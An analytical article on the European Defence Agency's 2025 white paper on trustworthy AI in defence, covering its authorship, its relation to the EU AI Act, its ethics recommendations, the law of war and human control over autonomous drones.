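# The European Defence Agency's white paper on trustworthy AI in defence

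## Where the white paper came from, what standing it has and how it was received

The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) is a 106-page white paper, with six annexes, on AI in military systems. Volunteers, most of them from arms and technology companies, wrote it with academics and defence ministry officials. They wanted to establish which properties an AI system needs before commanders and soldiers can reasonably rely on it, and how a developer could show that a system has them.

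The European Defence Agency (EDA) is the EU body that helps governments plan, develop and buy military equipment together. Under Article 42(3) of the Treaty on European Union, it identifies requirements, promotes measures, takes part in shaping armaments policy and assists the Council, where the member states' ministers meet. It cannot make rules for any country's army. In the agency's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), its chief executive, André Denk, aptly calls the 27 member states its "shareholders". The agency had 212 staff in 2025 and a general budget of about €57 million, plus larger sums that groups of states pay in for particular projects.

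### What the AI Act leaves out

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has been in force since August 2024. It sets duties for those who build or use risky systems but largely exempts armies. Under the provision on scope, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces online as *Article 2*, the Act does not apply to AI systems "where and in so far" as someone markets, deploys or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This exclusion covers both ministries and private companies, whether or not anyone has modified the system first.

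The word "exclusively" matters because much of the AI that armies want is dual-use, meaning that the same product serves civilian and military customers. Recital 24 of the Act explains how the rules apply to such products. If a company sells an object-recognition system to both an air force and a police force, it must comply with the Act, because law enforcement is not an excluded purpose. The air force can still use the system for defence. If the air force instead buys a purely civilian product and puts it to military use, that use is outside the Act, according to the recital's closing lines, which the data-protection firm DATUREX reproduces. The Act does cover a military system lent out for disaster relief, for as long as it does civilian work.

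The legislators gave two grounds for the exclusion in *Recital 24* (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The EU treaty leaves national security to the member states, and public international law already governs defence policy. The second ground is weaker for engineers than for lawyers, because international humanitarian law limits what a commander may attack but contains very little on how a manufacturer should document training data or test an image classifier. The AI Act works at that level of detail for civilian products, and defence had no EU-wide counterpart.

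Critics questioned the boundary early. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2022) pointed out that neither the Commission's draft nor the treaty provisions it cited defined "military purposes". The final Act still does not define the term. A contributor to Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional law, objected to the related distinction between national security, which the Act exempts, and public security, which it covers, because the two are hard to tell apart in practice. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, a book chapter, examines what the exemptions mean for fundamental rights and legal accountability.

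The white paper's working group knew that the EU's AI Act did not bind most of the systems it was writing about, but still took its definition of an AI system from the Act. It also expected the Act to have "a significant impact" on how people design and use AI across the EU. That is realistic for firms that sell to both military and civilian customers, since a product with civilian buyers has to meet the Act regardless of what a defence ministry requires. The paper's footnote on the military exclusion uses wording from an earlier draft of the Act, "if and insofar placed on the market", which also appears in Algolia's *Article 2*. The final text has the same substance but different wording, so the footnote is not a reliable source for quoting the law.

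### From workshop to publication

The European Defence Agency (EDA) has had an action plan on AI since 2020. According to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025), work under the plan covers a common taxonomy, an EU-wide data space, trusted AI and standardisation. In September 2023 the EDA held a "Trusted AI and Standardization Workshop". More than 200 people attended, and companies and academics submitted 50 proposals. The workshop's main result was the Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID) working group, whose members took on the job of turning the workshop's material into a white paper.

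Six sub-groups drafted the white paper in parallel, and the text was then harmonised and edited. It still shows signs of having been drafted separately. The group asks for the same "Data and AI Governance Framework" in three separate recommendations, and the published text contains broken cross-references, including one to a chapter 0.

The white paper's version table lists a first draft on 11 October 2024, a submission on 9 December to the EU's defence ministries for approval, and a submission on 31 March 2025 to the European Defence Agency (EDA) for permission to publish. The cover is dated 9 May 2025, and the EDA listed the paper on its website on 12 May.

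Sources differ slightly on what happened on 9 December. The version table lists it as the day of submission, and also names the ministries as reviewer and approver. One of the authors, Liisa Janssens, has a university catalogue entry for the paper (Costa Giraldo, De Jonge and colleagues, *White Paper Trustworthiness For AI in Defence*), which gives 9 December as the date the ministries officially approved it. Either they approved the text on the day it arrived, or one of the two records uses the date loosely. The EDA added to the confusion in its annual report for 2024, which dates publication to the end of that year and puts the working group at 70 experts. The white paper's appendix lists 42 names. The larger figure may include people who attended meetings without formally joining, but the agency has not explained it.

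### Who wrote it

Ten of the 16 named authors worked for companies. Airbus, Thales and the missile maker MBDA had two each, and the Spanish defence group Indra, the simulation-software company Ansys, 21strategies and De Jonge GmbH had one each. Three authors came from defence ministries (two from Italy's, one from Romania's), two from universities and one from the EDA. One of the two university authors, Janssens, is listed under TU Delft among the authors but under TNO, the Dutch applied-research organisation, in the list of members.

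That longer list adds a Spanish official, so three of the 27 defence ministries had a named member in the group. It includes no humanitarian or human-rights organisation.

There is a good case for staffing such a group this way, because people who get aircraft and missiles through certification know about problems that an outsider would be slow to think of. One of the group's examples is a model that engineers must update overnight, in time for the next day's mission, because the enemy has changed its manoeuvres. Civilian guidelines offer little help with this case in particular. Another example is fitting a demanding model onto an onboard computer that has little memory and must answer within a fixed time.

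The same people's employers have a commercial interest in the subject. Thales' *Trustworthy AI* describes the military domain as a significant part of the company's business. Some of the overlaps between the white paper and its authors' other work are quite specific. The group recommends a "W-shaped" lifecycle for developing AI, and Thales' *Building Trustworthy AI for Critical Systems* promotes the company's own W-shaped lifecycle with the help of Fateh Kaakai, a white-paper author. The group also praises the "commendable in-roads" made in the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a European fighter programme in which Airbus is a leading contractor. Airbus engineers had written the programme's paper on the subject, *The Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in FCAS* (Azzano, Boria and colleagues). Two of them then worked on the white paper, Bruno Carron as an author and Alexis De Cacqueray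 as a contributor.

None of this is improper. Specialists tend to recommend methods they helped to develop, and the white paper's front matter lists every affiliation. Quicker approval of updated models and public projects to develop use cases would suit the companies, but the group also asks for "product-neutral evaluations" of AI systems and for ethics training that would reach the people who design and procure them. The conflict of interest is easier to suspect in what the white paper omits. The AI Act bans certain civilian practices outright, whereas none of the white paper's 14 closing recommendations proposes a kind of system that armed forces should not field. This omission may reflect the group's membership or, equally, its brief, which was to gather standards and methods and left the political question of what to ban to others.

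### What it is, formally, and what is in it

The group introduces its work as "food for thought" and states that the recommendations create no commitment or obligation for the member states, so the ministries' approval did not bind them to carry anything out. The white paper is addressed first to defence ministries, which the group expected to evaluate the recommendations further, and second to industry. The recommendations were also meant to feed "partially" into a second version of the EDA's AI action plan.

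The early chapters cover what counts as an AI system, who has a stake in a military one, and which laws and civilian standards are relevant. The next chapter, on testing and evaluation, has a numbered list of trustworthiness properties for assessors to check, such as robustness and controllability. The chapter on human factors is based partly on the seven requirements in the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI, and the one on ethics contains an argument for deriving a system's requirements from values that engineers identify together with the people affected. An analysis of possible impacts, with military use cases, precedes the 14 recommendations. These include a European repository of AI risks in defence, a defence version of ALTAI (the self-assessment questionnaire that accompanies the 2019 guidelines), faster approval of updated models and more monitoring of systems in operation. The annexes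 comprise *Risk Assessment Guideline for AI-Based Systems Annex* (2025), metrics for the properties, *Reference Frameworks and Toolkits Examples Annex* (2025), further use cases, a case study in human factors, and lists of standards and regulations.

### The response

There seems to have been little public reaction to the white paper, and some of it came from people with a stake in it. In a short text titled *White paper*, the German cybersecurity company INFODAS called the document "a true milestone" because it officially recognised the importance of trustworthy AI to the defence community. INFODAS says its employee Frank Beer was one of the contributors to the white paper. The company's own text is an advertisement that ends with an offer to help customers choose and install AI, so its praise carries little weight.

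The clearest independent comment is Garbil (2025), *Securing Defence Autonomy in the Age of AI-Native Systems*, an article published in July 2025 on the website of The International Risk Podcast. Garbil treats the white paper and NATO's principles for responsible AI together as a sound framework for managing the risks of autonomous systems. The article is favourable and not very critical, and it overstates the force of the white paper, which is not binding. Garbil writes that the framework "mandates" a governance, risk and compliance approach across the whole lifecycle and "prescribes" zero trust, a security principle under which no component counts as safe by default.

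Garbil also describes ownership of risk as passing explicitly from one party to the next at every stage of a system's life. The white paper's passage on stakeholders is narrower and covers one formal transfer, from the supplier to the military user, on the grounds that the use of force belongs to the state. The article's closing remark, that frameworks like this one still need institutional will behind them, is sounder.

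Neither piece contains a sustained objection to the white paper. The most closely related civil-society criticism, from ECNL, came three years earlier and was aimed at the AI Act's exclusion. TU Delft's entry shows 25 downloads, but this is a poor measure of readership because most readers would get the paper from the EDA's site. The paper could have had influence without drawing public commentary, but it is unclear how often scholars have cited it, or whether national ministries or the European Defence Fund, which finances joint defence research, have drawn on it in their own documents.

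### What became of the recommendations

The EDA's own publications are better evidence, since the agency was supposed to act on the paper. In its report on 2024, the agency announced that the paper would shape the next steps for "AI Action Plan 2.0". In its report on 2025, published in April 2026, it mentions trustworthy AI only once, in a passage on a November 2025 meeting in Tallinn about autonomous systems. Participants discussed the need for secure datasets, standardised training methods and robust testing, "in line with" the existing action plan. The report does not mention the white paper, a version 2.0 of the action plan, a risk repository or a defence ALTAI.

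The European Defence Agency's list of publications from October 2024 to January 2026 includes an action plan on autonomous systems but no revised one on AI. In November 2026 the three newest thematic reports on the agency's site covered joint capability planning, defence spending and the agency's innovation hub. A year and a half after the white paper was published, the update that was meant to carry its recommendations forward had not appeared publicly. It may be circulating among ministries, because the EDA works for governments and need not publish everything it gives them.

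The working group recommended a risk repository, a central knowledge base that would sort risks by industry, use case and impact, pair them with mitigations, and take in new data from ongoing projects. It named existing models to copy, including MIT's AI risk repository, but did not say who should build the new one, with what budget or by when. The defence ALTAI questionnaire has the same problem. By contrast, the group explicitly gave the EDA the job of maintaining a shared database of AI technologies that Europe can use without depending on outsiders. The repository and the questionnaire depended on an action plan to assign them, and no public plan has done so.

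Other parts of the agency's AI work did progress. Digital Watch's *EU plans a secure military data space by 2030* reports that the EDA is leading the design of a European Defence Artificial Intelligence Data Space, with a military cloud for storage and a federated system for exchanging information between countries, and expects it to be fully operational by 2030. The data space was already part of the 2020 action plan, and the white paper's group treated it as already under way, so its progress owes little to the recommendations. The agency also updated its strategic research agenda in 2025 and planned a study of generative AI for defence. Both relate to the group's requests for a better AI taxonomy and a way to evaluate general-purpose models, but the annual report doesn't link them to those requests.

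In May 2026 the ministers who steer the agency agreed to strengthen it in steps over three years. The European Defence Agency (2026) said the first phase would concentrate on innovation, experimentation and buying equipment jointly. Nordic Defence Sector's *EU agrees on eight areas for defence cooperation* (2026) reported that in November the ministers endorsed eight areas for developing capabilities together, including cruise missiles and a secure defence cloud, and that the agency is to get a larger budget. Trustworthy AI is not a heading in the May programme, but it could still return under research and technology, where the ministers left the later phases to be worked out.

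## How the civilian requirements for trustworthy AI are adapted to defence

The working group did not write an ethics of military AI from scratch. It began with the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel of 52 specialists, published in April 2019. The guidelines are voluntary and contain seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight: people can question and overrule the system, and it respects their fundamental rights
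- technical robustness and safety: it withstands attacks, gives accurate and reproducible results, and has a fallback for when it fails
- privacy and data governance: its developers protect personal data and control the quality of all data and the access to it
- transparency: they can trace and explain its outputs, and they tell users about its limits
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: it has no unfair bias, people of differing abilities can use it, and those it affects have a say in its design
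- societal and environmental wellbeing: it does no damage to the environment, social life or democracy
- accountability: auditors can examine it, its owners report harm, and the people harmed can get redress

The experts mainly had civilian products in mind, but in a short passage they backed the European Parliament's call for a common, legally binding position on lethal autonomous weapons. The working group adopted their requirements but does not mention that passage.

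According to the European Defence Agency white paper, the agency will adopt all seven requirements, but the paper gives no date or procedure. The ethics chapter ends with ten recommendations, E01 to E10. Under E02, all design, use and testing of systems "shall" follow the seven requirements. E05 to E09 restate five of them one by one, often in the guidelines' own words. Robustness has no recommendation of its own, but much of the chapter on testing is about it. Societal and environmental wellbeing gets less attention. The ethics chapter refers readers to section 6.3 for a fuller discussion of all seven requirements, but that section has no entry on wellbeing. The paper covers it only in scattered places, such as under a property called sustainability, which concerns energy use.

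E02 also includes the claim that the AI Act "adopted" the seven requirements, which is only partly true. Recital 27 of the Act describes them as non-binding. Some of their content became law for high-risk civilian systems, in the articles on data governance, transparency, human oversight and robustness, but the Act leaves environmental sustainability in such systems to voluntary codes of conduct. The group's source is a Council text from 2022, when the Act was still under negotiation. The Act excludes military use, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) notes, yet a ministry that applied E02 to the letter would hold its weapons to a stricter rule than the EU sets for civilian products.

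### Hard cases

Transparency conflicts with military secrecy. The transparency requirement, E07, covers traceability, explainability and open communication about a system's limitations. In the annex on properties, the European Defence Agency working group adds that organisations should disclose the sources, quality and possible biases of their training data, and give "users and stakeholders" accessible documentation. But the group lists opponents among the stakeholders, and an enemy who learns that a recognition model was trained on few snowy landscapes could move in snow to avoid detection. The group asks how armies can reconcile secrecy with transparency. Its answer, that they should develop protocols that protect sensitive information while keeping the necessary transparency, largely restates the question.

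The annex's definition is a better solution because it covers only "appropriate" information. An operator could then learn the model's known weaknesses, while a cleared auditor, or a court after an incident, could see the full record. The white paper includes judges among those who must be able to assess a system, but the group did not work out who may see which information.

Under E06, all systems must prevent harm to privacy. The human factors chapter applies this to soldiers, who should know how the army will use data about them. This is sensible because a system that logs a drone pilot's every decision also collects evidence against the pilot. But the chapter leaves out the people armies watch. Reconnaissance consists largely of gathering information about people who have not agreed to it, so no commander could obey E06 as written. A usable version would have to specify whose privacy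 counts, and perhaps how long an army may keep what it gathers on civilians.

Non-discrimination needs rewording too. The annex defines bias as "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people or groups". But a targeting system has to treat people differently, and this definition would count even one that reliably spares ambulances as biased. The requirement in the 2019 guidelines covers only unfair bias, which applies well to defence. If a model has learned to associate a style of dress or an ethnic group with hostility, the consequences are worse in a war than in a credit check. Engineers would need a rule for which differences in treatment are legitimate, and the law of war provides one based on whether a person is a combatant or is taking a direct part in the fighting.

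E08 is the clearest example of a civilian requirement copied without adaptation. It requires AI systems to be usable by all people "regardless of their age, gender, abilities or characteristics", with special attention to persons with disabilities. The 2019 guidelines apply this requirement particularly to products that businesses sell to consumers, but E08 omits that qualification. Armies select their operators, and the white paper's human factors requirements include better selection and regular training. A more modest requirement would still be useful, for example that a headset should fit women as well as men.

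Redress appears in the group's summary of the seven requirements but in none of the ten recommendations. A villager whose house a drone has hit usually has no route comparable to the complaint a bank customer can make when wronged by an algorithm. The law of war makes states liable to pay compensation for violations, but it gives individuals no procedure for claiming it. Lawful attacks that harm civilians create no such liability. A defence version of this requirement would need at least a way for people outside the armed forces to report harm.

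### The argument against lists

After setting out the seven requirements, the European Defence Agency working group argues against lists of this kind. It writes that governments, companies and international bodies have published some 80 papers on the social and ethical aspects of AI, and that their lists largely agree. It finds these lists incomplete for defence because they omit effectiveness, proportionality, self-protection and peacekeeping. It also finds them too abstract to help developers turn values into functions, and says their weak theoretical basis leads them to present ordinary software qualities as ethical values. It adds that the lists do not show which value should take priority when two conflict, as freedom and security can.

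These are good objections, and they apply to the group's own work. Its list of 45 properties includes neither proportionality nor peacekeeping. It includes "AI self-protection", but this means guarding the software against reverse engineering and misuse, which is not what a soldier would mean by the term.

The critique is compatible with E02, which makes one of the criticised lists compulsory, if the list is a minimum and a separate process finds whatever else matters in a given system. The group never puts it this way, but it accepts that lists show what an organisation cares about, and it wants its process to catch any relevant value "even if not listed on any list". This reading answers the complaints about incompleteness and abstraction, but it helps less when values conflict. If secrecy conflicts with transparency, the people running the process can rank one above the other, but nobody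 can rank a compulsory minimum below something else. The minimum would have to be worded so that an army can always meet it, and E06 and E08 are not worded that way.

### Value-based engineering

The group recommends a process called value-based engineering, which Sarah Spiekermann and Till Winkler described in 2020. The engineering association IEEE standardised it in 2021, and it is now ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000. The process starts with a concept of operations, a plain-language document that describes one system, its surroundings, data flows and boundaries, and everyone it might affect. The developers imagine the system in use all over the world to spot effects that would be too small to notice in a pilot project.

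They and the other stakeholders then use three ethical theories (utilitarianism, virtue ethics and duty ethics) to describe the system's good and bad effects, name the values at stake and rank them. They turn the highest-ranked values into ethical value requirements, which state what stakeholders need from the system. Each requirement becomes either a software function or an organisational measure. Finally, the team asks what could prevent each requirement from being met. Small technical risks go onto the ordinary list of development tasks. A threat to a core value always counts as high risk and should lead to a separate assessment of the technology.

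A Value Lead, a member of the engineering team who knows both ethics and technology, runs all this work and keeps a record linking each design decision to the value behind it. Under E03, a named and certified Value Lead oversees every system throughout its lifecycle, and the same person is in charge of defining the requirements and identifying the values under E04 and E10. IEEE accredits Value Leads for a limited period and can withdraw the accreditation for misconduct.

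An invented example, not taken from the white paper, shows the steps. An army wants software that marks military vehicles in drone footage of a supply road, so that an officer can decide which to attack. The concept of operations lists the officer, the drone crew, enemy drivers, villagers and ambulance crews. Someone speaking for the ambulance crews points out that mud often hides the vehicles' markings. The group ranks the protection of medical transport among its highest priorities and writes a requirement that the software must not propose an ambulance as a target. Part of this requirement becomes a software function that refers any possible ambulance to a second person and, in tests, may miss no more than one ambulance in 200. Another part becomes a routine for staff, who update the map of hospital routes every morning. Because lives are at stake, the team treats poor camera resolution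 as a high risk.

The process turned a general value into something engineers can build and test. Somebody still had to choose the figure of one in 200, and the process guarantees at most a record of who chose it and why.

Spiekermann and Winkler want technology to support "what is good, true, beautiful, peaceful and worthy in life". According to the white paper, the resulting requirements should ensure that a system has no negative impact on society or the environment, a standard that a missile cannot meet. Even if defending a country protects peaceful life, one must still decide how much harm is acceptable for that purpose, and the law of war has more developed answers to that question than value-based engineering has.

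The people with the most to lose cannot attend the workshops either. The standard lets an advocate speak for absent groups, including minorities and the unborn, and the working group suggests that the Value Lead can count as one. That seems a mistake, because the Value Lead works in the team whose product the villagers have reason to fear. An advocate from outside the project would be more credible, though the need for security clearance would limit the choice.

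Certification is also a weak point. A developer can earn partial recognition just by showing that it followed the process, whatever the result. A Value Lead must demonstrate personal integrity, which the group says takes "a lifetime of practice", and it is hard to see how an examiner would test for that. The ethics chapter cites no military system built this way, so the case for using the method in defence rests on argument alone. But imagining worldwide use may suit weapons better than its inventors intended, because it makes a team consider what happens when the enemy has the same system.

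### A questionnaire for armed forces

The working group is also dissatisfied with the existing ALTAI questionnaire. It argues that a team that gives itself two out of five does not learn what to change to score four. People without training may treat the questions as a tick-box exercise, and procurement officers, trainers and pilots each need to know what a question means for their own job.

A defence version of ALTAI would therefore state, for each question, when in the lifecycle to ask it and how to act on the answer. It would cover the organisation around a system as well as the software, and teams would work through it in scenarios or serious games with a Value Lead. These changes would fix how people use ALTAI, but the group gives much less attention to the questions it is missing, such as how a system behaves near a hospital.

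The working group credits the forum of the Future Combat Air System programme with beginning to specialise ALTAI for defence. Azzano and colleagues meant their paper on the system to feed an "ethics by design" method for the same programme. The working group wants this work to go beyond rules of engagement, the orders that set out when troops may use force, and cover the whole lifecycle. AI4DEF, an EU-funded project, has also worked on a defence version of ALTAI. The white paper does not assess how far either of these earlier efforts got, although a third would naturally start from such an assessment.

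### What defence adds: NATO's principles and sovereignty

NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021 and reaffirmed them in 2024. They are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Since 23 of the 27 EU states belong to NATO, most European defence ministries have already accepted these principles. They overlap with the seven requirements but make lawfulness a separate principle. They have no counterpart to privacy or to societal and environmental wellbeing.

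Of these, the working group took only governability directly into its list of properties. Governability means that people use a system for its intended functions, can detect unintended consequences, and can disengage or deactivate the system if it misbehaves. The metrics that the European Defence Agency annex suggests for it include data quality, downtime, security incidents and user satisfaction, but none of them measures whether people can deactivate the system.

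The white paper defines sovereignty as a country's ability to analyse a situation, decide and act on its own. Sovereignty has no equivalent among the seven civilian requirements, because it protects a state from its suppliers rather than people from a system. The nine characteristics of sovereignty in the white paper come from EICACS, an EU-funded project on air combat, and include technological independence, control over infrastructure and having more than one source for critical parts.

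The white paper proposes that European forces weigh the risks of foreign technology that fails one of the nine requirements. It considers a ban on such technology too restrictive. A ban would indeed have serious drawbacks, since TensorFlow and PyTorch, two of the three machine-learning frameworks the paper names as candidates for assessment, began at Google and Meta. Under the proposed approach, a ministry could approve a non-European AI component if an independent monitoring function can detect unintended behaviour, for instance when an adversary exploits a hidden vulnerability.

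The argument holds for some dangers but not others. A monitor can catch a component that starts to behave oddly if someone has specified normal behaviour well enough and the monitor comes from a different supplier. It cannot help when a foreign government blocks updates or spare parts. The group's own table of hazards includes supply-chain dependence and the failure of a single critical supplier. A ministry needs stockpiles, source code or a second vendor to guard against those.

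### The law of war

Two rules are central to the law on attacks. Distinction requires armed forces to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. None of the 45 properties is called distinction or proportionality.

The European Defence Agency's annex on standards and regulations lists 27 "regulations", including national AI strategies, standards bodies and the working group itself, but no treaty on the conduct of war. Only two entries, the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation, are legislation, and neither governs a purely military operation. The annex of use cases lists applicable documents for each one. For a system that helps to assign weapons to threats, it refers to ISO and IEEE.

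The group acknowledges the law of war in general terms and warns that deploying AI in breach of legal standards could lead to war crimes. In the white paper's case study of an armed drone, it suggests that what the system learns "could be aligned" to humanitarian law. The drone cannot tell friend from foe, and the operator's main worry is hitting her own side. The paper later mentions civilians as something for operators to consider before they switch on the autonomous mode.

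The Dutch think tank HCSS (2025) warns that AI targeting tools may reduce proportionality assessments to "mere numerical computations" and push aside legal and ethical judgment. A score for proportionality could do the same, which is a respectable reason to keep it off a list of measurable properties. But the working group cannot have left it out because it lacks a metric, since the list includes sovereignty and usability, which also lack one. Distinction is easier to test, at least in part, because engineers can count how often a model mistakes a bus for a troop carrier. The general properties of accuracy and recognition would cover such a test, but they do not require an assessor to run it.

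The omission of legal weapons reviews is more surprising. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which binds all EU states, obliges a government to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The white paper's acquisition process includes a technical risk assessment before the final design review. That would be an obvious point to begin the legal review, but the description of the process does not mention one.

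E01 is the recommendation meant to secure legal compliance. It requires all design, use and testing to follow Article 2 of the EU treaty, "the Geneva Convention", the Ottawa Treaty and several human rights instruments. There are four Geneva Conventions, and the detailed rules on distinction and proportionality are in Additional Protocol I, which E01 does not name.

The Ottawa Treaty bans anti-personnel mines, which are munitions set off by a person's presence, proximity or contact. The ban would cover a buried device that uses AI to recognise a human being and explodes without an operator's decision. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026, all citing the threat from Russia. All five belong to the European Defence Agency, and their governments had announced or recommended withdrawal before the white paper appeared.

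E01 now recommends that these five countries obey a treaty they have deliberately left. The white paper is not binding, so this creates no legal conflict, but E01 no longer describes a standard that all the agency's members share. Rewording it to cover only the treaties each state has accepted would restore agreement but add nothing to existing law. The ban still matters in joint projects because the treaty also forbids its parties to help anyone develop or produce such mines, so a German or Spanish ministry could not help Poland build an AI-triggered one.

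## Human control and accountability

AI can let drones and missiles act independently of the people who launched them, much as a landmine acts long after the soldier who laid it has left. Military writers classify such weapons by the human's place in the "loop" of observing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the system waits for someone to approve each attack. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while someone watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody intervenes after activation. With a human before the loop, people exercise control in advance, through rules and settings, because they expect no chance to do so later. A weapon can have a human before the loop and still have no human in the loop after launch.

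The European Defence Agency working group mentions humans in, on and out of the loop without defining these terms. It expects all three as "new types of autonomy", although most armed drones already have a human in the loop. Its two examples of existing systems that act without a human decision are Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets, and the weapons that protect ships at close range. Schraagen (2024) points out in *Introduction to Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* that the ships' weapons do not need AI, because conventional programming is enough.

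Three more terms describe how much control people have over a system. Controllability, number 11 in the group's list of properties, allows "a human or another external agent" to intervene in how a system functions, so the agent could be another computer program. Governability, number 15, is the broader NATO principle, which also covers how people use a system. The term "meaningful human control" appears only in brackets after the word "controllability", and the definition of controllability does not mention it. The European Defence Agency's *Human Factors Case Study Annex* (2025) defines it as the need for humans to maintain control, "directly or indirectly", over the decisions of autonomous systems.

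An operator might have a working stop button but have to supervise 30 drones and react within four seconds. The system would be controllable and nominally governable, but few people would call the operator's control meaningful. Meaningful control also requires time, information and attention, which engineers cannot provide through the machine alone.

### Why the operator cannot be the only safeguard

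The white paper's chapter on human factors, the study of how people work with equipment and each other, treats a weapon as part of a socio-technical system. This system includes the crew, their training, the chain of command and the law as well as the technology. A change in one part affects the others, so a new drone may require different recruits or different orders.

Designers often rely on a person to take over when technology fails, which the working group considers unsafe if there is no other backup. Automation turns operators into "overseers" who may be bored for hours and then have too much to do at once. In one scenario from the European Defence Agency's *Use Cases for AI in Defence Annex* (2025), air-defence crews depend on an AI-managed network of radars, cameras and microphones. When some sensors fail, the crews have to work out what is happening by talking to each other, which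 takes time they may not have. The group wants crews to practise regularly with different parts of the network missing.

The white paper also prefers the term "system error" to "human error". One of its sources is a 2016 study of Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, suddenly flying by hand, stalled the aircraft. Blaming the pilots is partly accurate, but it leaves the next crew with the same sensors, displays and training.

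The chapter ends with 18 human-factors requirements. The group agreed on them through several months of discussion, which it acknowledges was not a formal process. The requirements are sensible but contain no thresholds. For example, the group warns against overloading operators but does not suggest how many drones one person may supervise or how long a decision should take.

### A drone that nobody can call back

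The case study in the human-factors annex is a hard test of these requirements. An operator is helping to defend a position against a larger force, and enemy armoured personnel carriers are approaching. She flies small explosive drones by video link. Jamming often cuts the link, so her newest drone can finish an attack by itself using its own camera. This is only the third time she has used it in the field.

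She keeps the autonomous mode off while the drone crosses her own lines. The carriers are moving fast and raising dust, which might confuse the software. Then a colleague who is attacking manually loses the connection on the final approach. She switches the autonomous mode on, her teammate confirms that friendly troops are far enough away, and she confirms one carrier as the target. The video cuts out when the drone is several hundred metres from the carrier, and from then on she cannot abort the attack. Her teammate, watching through another drone high above, reports that the carrier is immobilised.

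The drone's operator decided which vehicle to attack, when, and in which mode until the signal failed. Her commanders had already decided to use this kind of drone under heavy jamming, and engineers had decided what it would do without a link. Once the link was lost, nobody could intervene. The white paper concludes that a human-in-the-loop solution "seems impossible" in this situation. It relies instead on a human before the loop, with commanders setting rules of engagement, doctrine and priorities for recovery in advance.

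Like an artillery shell, the drone cannot be recalled, but gunners know roughly where a shell will land, and a shell does not look for a new target. The group asks whether a drone that loses its target would search for the same vehicle or a different one, and nothing in the story suggests that the operator knows. If the drone can hit only the carrier she confirmed, and otherwise crashes, her confirmation covers the whole attack. If it can switch to another vehicle, no human has chosen that vehicle, which might belong to her own side because the software cannot tell the two sides apart.

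Five of the 18 requirements bear most directly on her situation:

| Requirement | What it asks for | The drone case |
|---|---|---|
| HF-05 | Clear roles at every level of autonomy and during changes between levels | Not met: the group writes that regulation has yet to make clear who has authority and who is responsible |
| HF-06 | Enough transparency, including through training and rules of engagement, for people to anticipate the system's behaviour | Mostly not met: she knows which mode is on, but apparently not what happens if the drone loses its target |
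| HF-08 | Interfaces that show throughout who has control | Met until the link fails, since she must confirm both the mode and the target; after that she has no feedback |
| HF-12 | Modelling of situations in which a person is the main backup, such as a lost connection | Unclear: she has trained on the drone but has never lost the signal this far from a target |
| HF-18 | Systems that people can observe, predict, understand and direct | Not met after the signal fails: her teammate can still watch the attack, but neither of them can direct it |

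The European Defence Agency group is more optimistic about a similar scenario in the annex of use cases, UC08, titled "Meaningful Human Control". It expects that a swarm may need fewer operators, and that full autonomy can add a safeguard because people could instruct the weapon never to fire on humans in a certain area. That safeguard depends on how well the software detects people, and it would do little to protect passengers in a personnel carrier, because they are out of sight.

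UC08 is more useful on what operators need to see. They should know when they are in control, when they have given up control, and what the weapon will probably do after losing its connection. The group lists "select new target" as one possible behaviour and says the behaviour should follow the rules of engagement, but does not discuss whether a weapon that is out of contact should ever have this option.

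The list of requirements that UC08 affects also has errors. It omits HF-05 and HF-08, which cover roles and who has control. It also lists accountability twice among the properties and leaves out responsibility. These are probably clerical mistakes, but an engineer working from the list would miss much of what the use case is about.

### Supporting human decisions or replacing them

The white paper contains two positions on how much autonomy AI should have. In the chapter on law, the European Defence Agency group writes that AI "should augment human decision-making rather than replace it", particularly in military applications. In the chapter on ethics, the group accepts that autonomous systems may be "preferred or necessary" when time is short, or when human intervention is impractical or more dangerous.

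There are good arguments both for and against requiring a person to approve each use of force. A person can notice something the system was not programmed to look for, such as a driver waving a white cloth, and in many attacks there is time to look. Shany (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, also connects meaningful human control with human dignity and the importance of choice. But when a missile is seconds away from a ship, a sailor who must approve every shot will either approve them all without exercising judgment or be too late.

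The exception is very broad, however. Much of combat is time-sensitive, and jamming is routine in the group's own case study. "Preferred" is also a much weaker test than "necessary". The group asks for "rigorous ethical guidelines and fail-safe mechanisms" in these cases but doesn't describe them. An exception limited to shooting down incoming missiles and drones would cover the ship but not the attack on the personnel carriers, and the group would have to justify that kind of attack separately.

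The group says the philosopher Linda Eggert warns against treating meaningful human control as a solution to the problems of autonomous weapons. Her argument in the cited work, *Rethinking 'Meaningful Human Control'* (2024), is more radical than this. She examines three expectations people have of human control: that weapons will comply with the law, that they will respect human dignity, and that someone will be responsible for wrongful harm.

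Eggert argues that killing can be lawful and still wrong, for instance when civilians die as a side effect of an attack in an unjust war. A human who keeps a weapon within the law therefore does not guarantee moral conduct. Human control does not guarantee respect for dignity either. It can provide a basis for responsibility, but mainly because the person in control could have intervened and failed to.

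Eggert also distinguishes control before activation from control afterwards. Many people shape a weapon before its launch, but critics of autonomous weapons are worried about what happens after it. If life-and-death decisions require human control at that point, a weapon that selects its own targets can never meet the requirement, and arguments for meaningful human control are in effect arguments for a ban. The white paper omits this conclusion, which matters for the drone case because an operator who has lost the signal cannot be at fault for failing to intervene. On Eggert's reasoning, losing the video removes the main basis for holding the operator responsible, leaving only the decision to activate the drone.

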